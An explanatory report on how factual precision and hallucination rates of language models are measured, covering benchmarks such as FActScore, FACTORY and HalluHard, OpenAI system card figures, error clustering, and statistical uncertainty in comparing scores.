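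### Rare subjects

Models learn more reliably about subjects that appear often in their training text. In the 2023 human study, Min and colleagues grouped people by how often they appear in such text. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80 percent for the people who appear most often to 16 percent for those who appear least. The 16 percent covers only the people for whom it produced an answer.

Access to a search engine didn't remove the effect. PerplexityAI's precision was half as high for obscure people as for well-known ones, although earlier studies had found that search made short answers about rare subjects almost as accurate as those about common ones. A biography needs many facts, and a search about an obscure person may return only a few of them.

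Similar differences appear within a single field. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models invent packages, functions or installation commands when they write code. GPT-5 did so in 29 percent of its answers about Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, but in 62 percent of its answers about Elixir and 63 percent about Scala.

However, errors don't keep increasing as subjects become rarer. Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, and about ones they had made up. One question asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which doesn't exist. Models tended to decline questions about the invented items and guess at answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure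 item appears in the training text just enough to encourage a guess.

### Detailed questions

A model may know enough to introduce a subject but not enough to answer a detailed question about it. LongFact includes a request for an overview of the International Monetary Fund, and a model with search could answer it by copying the start of a Wikipedia article. A typical FACTORY question is about the challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and how the team performed in the league and cups.

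In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) started from the titles of Wikipedia entries. For each title, they retrieved passages from MassiveDS, a large collection of texts, and had Llama models write questions. They discarded the questions that the models labeled unanswerable from the passages. Of the rest, they kept only those on which the models' precision was below 60 percent.

Next, 39 annotators spent about five minutes on each question. They checked that each one asked for facts, made sense on its own, could be answered from trustworthy public sources and had an answer that would not change over time. They edited or rejected about 20 percent of the questions, which left 10,156. For FACTORY Hard, the researchers selected 421 questions on which some Claude and GPT models had a precision of around 50 percent.

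The FACTORY researchers then tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and gave each model 20 retrieved passages per question. Annotators checked 100 sentences per model from each prompt set, searching the web for about 12 minutes per sentence. Precision was over 90 percent for most models on LongFact, about 85 percent on FactBench Hard, 75 percent on FACTORY and 60 percent on FACTORY Hard. In this study, 40 percent is the share of unsupported claims on FACTORY Hard, although Chen and colleagues give about 40 percent as the precision of leading models on FACTORY.

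Prompts chosen because certain models scored low on them will produce low scores for those models. The FACTORY Hard prompts are also difficult for models that weren't used to choose them. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, both scored about 22 percent when measured with VeriScore. The figure of 60 percent from human checkers is much higher partly because the models in that test had retrieved passages to work from, and perhaps also because the checkers found evidence that VeriScore's searches missed.

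To separate the effect of obscure subjects from that of demands for detail, the FACTORY researchers took 100 prompts from FACTORY Hard and replaced each with about two general questions on the names in it. The McCarthy question, for example, would become one question about McCarthy and another about his club. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were substantially more precise on the general questions than on the original prompts. But they still did worse than models usually do on LongFact-style tests, so both the obscure subjects and the demands for detail contribute to the difficulty.

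Precision on detailed questions also depends on how much a model says about facts it hasn't learned. After Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for precision and relevance, its score on FACTORY Hard rose from 22.2 to 54.8 percent. The model was trained on its own answers, without new documents, so it probably learned to make safer statements more than it learned new facts. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's in only 47 percent of comparisons on that set.

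### Claims late in an answer

In the 2023 biographies, later claims were significantly less precise than earlier ones for all three systems. Min and colleagues offer two explanations. Biographies usually start with facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, and an early mistake can lead to others. The later experiments by Zhao and colleagues favoured the first explanation.

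If a model states its most reliable facts first, precision should fall earlier in answers about rarer topics. The model might have 40 reliable facts about a famous politician and only five about a minor one. If each biography made 40 claims, the famous politician's would stay accurate to the end, while the minor politician's would start to go wrong after a sentence or two. Comparing precision at the same position in biographies of well-known and obscure people would test this.

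Errors can also build up over a conversation. In HalluHard, another model reads the conversation so far and asks two follow-up questions. Error rates rose in later turns on legal, research and medical questions. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, they found that 4 to 20 percent of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later.

Repeated references probably explain only part of the rise. In legal conversations, the questioning model is instructed to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, so later questions may be harder. In programming conversations, follow-up questions tended to narrow the task to one function or one error, and the error rate fell over the conversation.

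### Missing knowledge or missing evidence?

Obscure subjects are hard for the checker as well as the model. Some of ChatGPT's failed claims about the rarest people could be true but missing from Wikipedia. PerplexityAI could also find facts on the wider web that annotators could not confirm in Wikipedia.

Flawed questions can also lower precision without testing what a model knows. FACTORY reports a LongFact prompt that asks who Emilia Chico is, although she isn't well known, and another that asks about the United States' role in the Treaty of Tordesillas, signed in 1494. One prompt in FactBench Hard asks for the strongest countries in the game *Civilization 5*. About 16 percent of FactBench Hard prompts contain words such as "best" or "top", which suggests that they ask for opinions, and checkers often mark opinions as inconclusive.

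The test with general questions does not separate the two problems, because VeriScore may also have trouble finding evidence about obscure names. A better experiment would vary the checker's evidence and the model's evidence one at a time.

1. Ask a model about common and rare people, without search, and check its answers against Wikipedia.
2. Keep the answers the same, but have specialists check them again with books, archives and full web pages. Any rise in precision comes from evidence that the first check lacked.
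3. Give the model the specialists' documents, ask the same questions and have the specialists check the new answers against those documents. Any further rise comes mainly from knowledge that the model lacked.

Suppose precision on rare people is 40 percent in the first step, 55 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third. Then missing evidence accounts for 15 points of the shortfall and missing knowledge for 35. The remaining 10 points are errors the model made even when it had the documents. Running the same steps for common people would show how much each cause contributes to the gap between the groups.

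The order of the steps matters. If researchers gave the model the Wikipedia article before it answered, then checked its answers against the same article, precision would rise partly because the model would make fewer mistakes and partly because it would stop mentioning true facts that the article leaves out.

### Law, medicine and research

HalluHard applies a stricter test to fields where errors can have serious consequences. It contains 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an earlier set that includes bar exam questions, and the medical ones from published guidelines. Half of the research questions concern papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half papers with more than 1,000.

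Models must cite a source for each factual statement. The checker extracts only claims that come with a citation, and a claim passes only if its source exists as described and fully backs it. For example, one claim is that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. It fails because the cited paper exists but says that the answers should not change over time.

Plain precision would count a claim as supported if any accepted evidence backed it. HalluHard counts a true claim as an error if the cited source doesn't contain it, or if the citation gives the wrong year for a court case. It also leaves out claims without a citation, which plain precision would include. Subtracting HalluHard's error rate from 100 therefore doesn't give a model's factual precision.

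These are the error rates that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026 for some of the models.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
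| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

These models date from the second half of 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, as GPT-5.2 did compared with GPT-5. Fan and colleagues cite a much lower error rate, around 1 percent, for GPT-5 models on LongFact's easier prompts, even without web browsing. We can't attribute the whole difference to the topics, because HalluHard also requires models without search to recall exact references from memory.

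The models mostly fail on what a source contains. On research questions without search, 28.1 percent of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims had a faulty reference and 73.8 percent were not backed by the source. Search reduced these figures to 6.4 and 51.6 percent. Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title is repeated across the web, while its details often appear only in the full text. The models also could not open PDF files from the links they found, which made those details hard to check.

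Like the third step of the experiment, search gives the model more evidence and leaves the checker unchanged. Search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's error rate on research questions by 54 percentage points, which suggests that the checker's lack of evidence was not the main problem there. On legal questions, it reduced the rate by 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and slightly raised it for GPT-5.2-thinking.

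The checker reads full pages and PDFs, not just search snippets. On just over 120 claims about research, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0 percent of verdicts about references and 87.9 percent of verdicts about content. SAFE agreed with them on 94.0 and 81.8 percent. The checker's disagreement rate of about 12 percent on content is too small to explain error rates of 75 percent or more, but it could matter when two models' scores are only a few points apart.

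Fan and colleagues check five randomly chosen claims per answer to limit costs. They argue that this also makes it easier to compare models that write short answers with models that write long ones. However, a model can still lower its error rate by making only a few safe claims.

### How the mix of topics changes a ranking

An average over topics depends on how much weight each topic gets. If *w* is the share of prompts about rare subjects, and a model's precision is *P*<sub>c</sub> on common subjects and *P*<sub>r</sub> on rare ones, its average is

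$$P = (1-w)P_c + wP_r$$

Suppose model A's precision is 98 percent on common subjects and 60 percent on rare ones, while model B's is 95 and 75 percent.

| Share of prompts about rare subjects | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| 80% | 67.6% | 79.0% |

With both models unchanged, B scores higher than A once rare subjects make up more than a sixth of the prompts. A is therefore the better choice for someone who mostly asks about famous people, and B is better for a local historian.

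The mix of topics answered can also differ between models that receive the same prompts, if one declines some of them. Suppose half the prompts concern rare subjects and model A declines half of those. If its precision on the rest stays the same, its average rises from 79.0 to 85.3 percent, just above model B's 85.0. In practice, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused noticeably more often than other models.

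Pooling claims has a similar effect. If A answers every prompt but makes 40 claims about each common subject and only 10 about each rare one, its pooled precision is 90.4 percent. B makes 40 claims about every subject and still scores 85.0 percent.

In the results from Chen and colleagues, removing one prompt set changes which of two models scores higher. Averaged over all six prompt sets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.0 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7. Without FACTORY Hard, DeepSeek-R1 would lead by 50.7 to 49.5.

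HalluHard's overall ranking also depends on how much each field counts. When the four fields count equally, Claude Opus 4.5 with search has an average error rate of 30.2 percent and GPT-5.2-thinking with search has 38.2. If programming counted for 60 percent and the other fields shared the rest equally, GPT-5.2-thinking would be ahead, with 27.7 percent against 29.6. The average also mixes two measures, the share of answers with an error for programming and the share of claims that are wrong for the other fields. The scores for each field are therefore more useful than the average for choosing a model for legal work or programming.

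## How should a score near 95 percent be read?

A precision of 95 percent means that one claim in 20 lacks support, so the number of unsupported claims in an answer depends on its length. If an answer has *n* claims and each has a chance *p* of being supported, it contains *n*(1 − *p*) unsupported claims on average. If the errors are also independent, the chance that it contains none is

$$P(\text{no unsupported claims}) = p^n$$

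At 95 percent, an answer with 40 claims has two unsupported ones on average, and only 13 percent of such answers have none.

| Precision | Unsupported claims in a 40-claim answer | 10-claim answers with none | 40-claim answers with none | 100-claim answers with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0 | 35% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 2.0 | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 0.8 | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 90% | 67% | 37% |
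| 99.7% | 0.1 | 97% | 89% | 74% |

Raising precision from 95 to 98 percent removes 60 percent of the errors, since 5 unsupported claims in every 100 become 2. The same three-point gain from 50 percent would remove only 6 percent of the errors. Near the top of the scale, the share of unsupported claims is therefore easier to interpret than precision. But relative changes can mislead too. Going from 99.5 to 99.8 percent also removes 60 percent of the errors, but for answers with 40 claims each, that means only about one fewer error in every eight answers.

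The average number of errors doesn't help a reader find them. If a 40-claim answer has two unsupported claims, a reader who checks 10 claims at random will miss both 56 percent of the time.

### Clustered errors

The figure of 13 percent is calculated as if errors were spread at random. In practice they tend to cluster, because a model that has little information about a subject gets many facts about it wrong, and a model that confuses two people can get most of a biography wrong. At the same precision, clustering leaves more answers free of errors, since a second error in the same answer doesn't increase the number of flawed answers.

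| How the errors are spread over 40-claim answers | Precision | Answers with no unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two in every answer | 95% | 0% |
| Independently | 95% | 13% |
| A fifth of the answers have a precision of 79%, the rest 99% | 95% | 54% |
| One answer in 20 is wrong throughout, the rest are perfect | 95% | 95% |

If a fifth of the answers have a precision of 79 percent, those answers average 8.4 unsupported claims each and the others average 0.4. This concentration of errors helps readers who know which subjects are risky, but other readers may trust a very poor answer because the previous few were good.

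The spread of the per-answer scores indicates how strongly errors cluster within answers. If precision is 95 percent, each answer has 40 claims, and errors are independent, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If the measured standard deviation is 8 points, most of the variation comes from real differences between answers. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for such data, about 48 percent of the answers would then have no unsupported claims.

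### GPT-5 on ChatGPT-like prompts

OpenAI's GPT-5 results from August 2025 include a score close to 95 percent. The models had web access and answered prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI found that 4.5 percent of the claims by gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, were wrong. The last column below is calculated from the published figures, assuming that each error rate pools the claims from all answers.

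| Model | Claims wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

These answers are much shorter than the 40-claim example, so an error rate of about 5 percent produces only one wrong claim in every three answers. If the errors were independent, about 29 percent of gpt-5-thinking's answers would contain at least one. Only 4.8 percent of its answers contain a major error. Either most of the wrong claims were minor, or the major ones were concentrated in a few answers. The published figures don't show which.

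The share of claims that were wrong was 65 percent lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, the earlier reasoning model, and 78 percent fewer of its answers had a major error. It gave only 6 percent fewer correct claims per answer, so it didn't become more accurate simply by saying less. OpenAI's automatic grader is imperfect, so the improvement over o3 is more reliable than the 4.5 percent figure.

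### Prompt sets that no longer separate the top models

gpt-5-thinking looks almost perfect on prompts from two public tests. OpenAI found error rates of 0.7 to 1.0 percent with web access, and also ran the prompts without it. LongFact-Concepts asks about broad concepts, and LongFact-Objects asks about specific things such as people or places. The table gives the percentage of wrong claims, first with web access and then without.

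| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7 / 1.1 | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 / 0.9 | 1.9 / 3.1 | 2.1 / 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 / 5.9 | 5.1 / 7.9 | 5.7 / 24.2 |
| o4-mini | 3.1 / 2.3 | 4.1 / 9.6 | 5.1 / 37.7 |
| gpt-5-main | – / 0.8 | – / 1.3 | – / 6.9 |
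| GPT-4o | – / 0.9 | – / 1.1 | – / 5.6 |

With web access, gpt-5-thinking therefore has an error rate of 4.5 percent on ChatGPT-like prompts and about 1 percent on public prompts. Both the prompts and the grading procedures differ, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from each.

LongFact no longer separates the best models. Without web access, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had slightly lower error rates on it than gpt-5-thinking. But on ChatGPT-like prompts with web access, GPT-4o's error rate was almost three times that of gpt-5-thinking. When every strong model is wrong about 1 percent of the time, the checker's mistakes could also account for much of the remaining measured error.

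The FActScore prompts still separate some models when they have no web access, with error rates from 3.7 to 37.7 percent. But the two best models, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, are tied both with web access, at 1.0 percent, and without it. On SimpleQA's short questions, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent correctly without web access and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 22 percent. In a long answer, the smaller model can stick to facts it can recall, so its precision is a poor measure of how much it can't recall.

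Scores have also levelled off near 95 percent on one of OpenAI's medical tests, which grade answers against lists of criteria. Every main model from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra scored between 94.4 and 96.3 on HealthBench Consensus, while scores on the harder HealthBench Professional rose from 46.2 to 64.7. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI recommends the harder test because the original HealthBench is close to the point where remaining differences are noise. LongFact seems to have reached a similar point.

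### OpenAI's reports since GPT-5

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, again used prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.2 did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With web access, fewer than 1 percent of its claims were wrong in each of five fields, including law and finance. The model's much higher error rate on HalluHard's legal questions doesn't conflict with this, because that test is harder and has strict citation rules.

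According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, the GPT-5.2 card also gives new figures for the original GPT-5. They differ greatly from those in GPT-5's own card.

| Model and source | Claims wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking, December 2025 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
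| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, GPT-5's share of wrong claims fell by three quarters, while its share of answers with a major error rose by half. A much larger number of claims found per answer in the later test is a more likely explanation than an update to the model, which is unlikely to have moved the two rates in opposite directions. If answers still had about 7.5 claims each, an error rate of 1.1 percent would give about 8 wrong claims per 100 answers. Nearly all of those would have to be major errors in separate answers for 7.3 percent of answers to contain one.

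Within the December test, the error rate fell by 27 percent. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8 percent with the 4.5 percent from August would instead suggest a fall of 82 percent. OpenAI's cautious wording and Aigazine's headline of a 40 percent cut describe the same small differences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 30 percent fewer answers with errors than GPT-5.1, with search and the maximum reasoning effort.

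In 2026, OpenAI mostly tested its models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

| New model | Prompts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Flagged conversations | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, 3% fewer answers with an error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Flagged conversations | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Three difficult sets | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% lower error rates |
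| GPT-6 Astra | Flagged conversations | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors |

The 23 percent figure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* card is ambiguous. If GPT-5.4's precision was above 81 percent, a 23 percent increase would take GPT-5.5 above 100 percent. So either GPT-5.4 scored no higher than about 81 percent on the flagged conversations, or the figure means 23 percent fewer errors. Cutting errors by 23 percent would raise a model's precision from 95 to about 96.2 percent.

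thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that flagged conversations also favour new models, because they come from older models' failures. Suppose two models each fail on 10 percent of all prompts, independently of each other. On the prompts the older model gets wrong, it fails every time and the newer one fails 10 percent of the time, although they are equally accurate overall. The effect should be smaller in OpenAI's tests, since users flagged conversations with several earlier models.

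OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-6 Astra card also report how often a model repeats the specific error a user flagged. Both new models repeated these errors significantly less often than their predecessors. This measure is useful for checking whether known errors persist, but it favours new models even more strongly, because an older model made the flagged errors.

The August test gives better evidence of general improvement. OpenAI used flagged conversations, fact-heavy prompts typical of ChatGPT, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were about 60 percent lower on all three, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on choosing prompts that older models were known to get wrong. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates fell by over 60 percent on the medical, legal and financial prompts and by about 30 percent on the other two sets.

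Successive reports also use different comparison models, so multiplying their improvements would not give the total progress since GPT-5. The July test compared Sol with GPT-5.5 and found a slight improvement, while the August test compared an updated Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default for everyday chats. OpenAI says that error rates on these difficult prompts don't represent ordinary use, so readers can't infer from them whether GPT-6 Astra's everyday precision is 98 or 99.5 percent.

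OpenAI still used the flagged-conversation test in October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

### When is a gap between two scores real?

Even with a fixed scoring method, a score depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. If per-answer scores have a standard deviation of *s* and there are *n* independent prompts, the standard error of the average is

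$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 250 prompts and a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is 0.5 points, so a measured score of 95 percent is compatible with a long-run average of about 94 to 96 percent on similar prompts.

The calculation must treat each answer, not each claim, as one observation. If each answer has 40 claims, the test has 10,000 claims, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of only 0.2 points. But claims in the same answer share a subject and tend to be wrong together, so the true standard error is more than twice as large. Prompts can also cluster by topic. LongFact has 60 questions on each of its 38 topics, so the standard error of a LongFact score may be larger than the formula gives.

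In its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI describes a related weakness in the confidence intervals for its capability tests. It calculates them from repeated attempts at the same problems, which leaves out the variation between problems, so the intervals can be too narrow, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 100 percent. For factual precision, researchers can avoid this by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole prompts from the test and recalculating the score. This method also suits scores near 100 percent, where a few very poor answers have a large influence. One biography of the wrong person that scores zero lowers a 250-prompt average by about 0.4 points.

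If two models answer separate sets of 250 prompts, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 0.7 points. Two equally precise models would score a point or more apart about 16 percent of the time, so a one-point gap doesn't show that one model is more precise.

Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt usually helps, because an obscure subject tends to lower both scores. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts, the standard error of the gap is

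$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r\,s_A s_B}{n}}$$

The table applies this to 250 prompts and a standard deviation of 8 points for both models. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of one point.

| Correlation between the models' scores | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or separate prompts) | 0.72 points | ±1.4 points | about 1,000 per model |
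| 0.5 | 0.51 points | ±1.0 points | about 500 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 points | ±0.6 points | about 200 |

Readers can't see this advantage when a developer publishes only two averages and two standard errors, because they need the score for each prompt to calculate the correlation.

Testing more prompts doesn't make scores comparable when the scoring methods differ. Song and colleagues measured GPT-4o's precision at 85.4 percent on 50 LongFact questions with VeriScore, while OpenAI's o3-based checker found errors in about 1 percent of GPT-4o's claims on LongFact. The gap of more than 13 points is far too large to be due to chance. Part of it may come from claims that neither checker could settle, since VeriScore counts them as unsupported and OpenAI's checker has a separate "unsure" label. A model that scores 90 percent with VeriScore could therefore be more accurate than one that scores 95 percent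 with another method.

Choosing the best of several runs also distorts a comparison. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's blog post on GPT-6 Astra includes the disclaimer that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort," where effort means how long the model reasons before it answers. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the best of five runs will on average be about 0.6 points above the model's true average. The maximum can show what a model is capable of, but users who choose another effort setting may get less accurate answers.

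### Other figures called "hallucination rates"

Some published "hallucination rates" are far higher than any of the claim error rates above. DEV Community's *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate* discusses a figure of 86 percent for GPT-5.5 from AA-Omniscience, a test of short factual questions by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It excludes the questions that the model got right, so the figure doesn't mean that 86 percent of GPT-5.5's claims are wrong.

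The same calculation on OpenAI's SimpleQA results shows how much the denominator matters.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, among questions attempted | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

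The last column measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rate is 89 percent for gpt-5-thinking, which has the most right answers, and 35 percent for gpt-5-thinking-nano, which has a fifth as many. This rate is worth measuring, but a model with a high rate can still give few wrong answers overall if it knows almost everything in the test.

A commenter on the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2* similarly notes that such a rate doesn't show how likely a user is to meet an error in everyday use. That also depends on how often the model lacks the answer and how closely the user's questions resemble the test. Another commenter, who says they work at OpenAI, adds that the test has no web search and doesn't reward a model for expressing partial doubt, and that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy.

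Even the share of short questions a model answers wrongly differs from the share of wrong claims in its long answers. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 40 percent of SimpleQA questions but on 1.1 to 3.7 percent of its claims in long answers. The model chooses which facts to state in a long answer but is asked for a particular one on SimpleQA. OpenAI calls both figures a "hallucination rate" in the same system card.

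The term has a third meaning on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. As DEV Community explains, the model summarises a document, and the test measures how often the summary adds something that the document doesn't contain. The model doesn't need to know any facts to do well, which helps explain why this leaderboard ranks models differently from AA-Omniscience.

### What to publish with the score

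Readers need enough detail about a precision score to tell what it measures and whether they can compare it with another. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Small details of the set-up can change results. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier tests.

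The table shows what a complete entry could look like for an invented model.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 95.2% supported, 1.1% contradicted, 3.7% undecided |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 0.5 points, calculated over prompts |
| Answers with no unsupported claims | 46% |
| Detail level | 36 supported claims out of 38 per answer, on average |
| Recall | 41% of the reference facts, with the list published |
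| Prompts | 250 prompts drawn at random from a named public set |
| Missing answers | 6 declined and 2 with no claims, all left out of the average |
| Averaging rule | Average of per-answer scores (pooled score: 94.6%) |
| Scoring method | Names and versions of the extractor and checker, and a saved copy of the evidence |
| Checker's accuracy | Accepts 97% of supported and 30% of unsupported claims, based on 1,500 human labels |
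| Model settings | Exact version, web access on, medium reasoning effort, average of three runs |

OpenAI deducts points on HealthBench, its health benchmark, when answers run past 2,000 characters, because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. GPT-5.1's answers averaged about 4,200 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 64.2 to 50.9. Factual precision has no agreed adjustment for length, so readers need to see the number of claims per answer next to the score.

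Developers could also publish every answer with its claims and verdicts. Readers could then recalculate the averages, compare two models prompt by prompt and check a sample of the verdicts. If some prompts come from private conversations, developers could still publish the number of supported, contradicted and undecided claims for each of those prompts.
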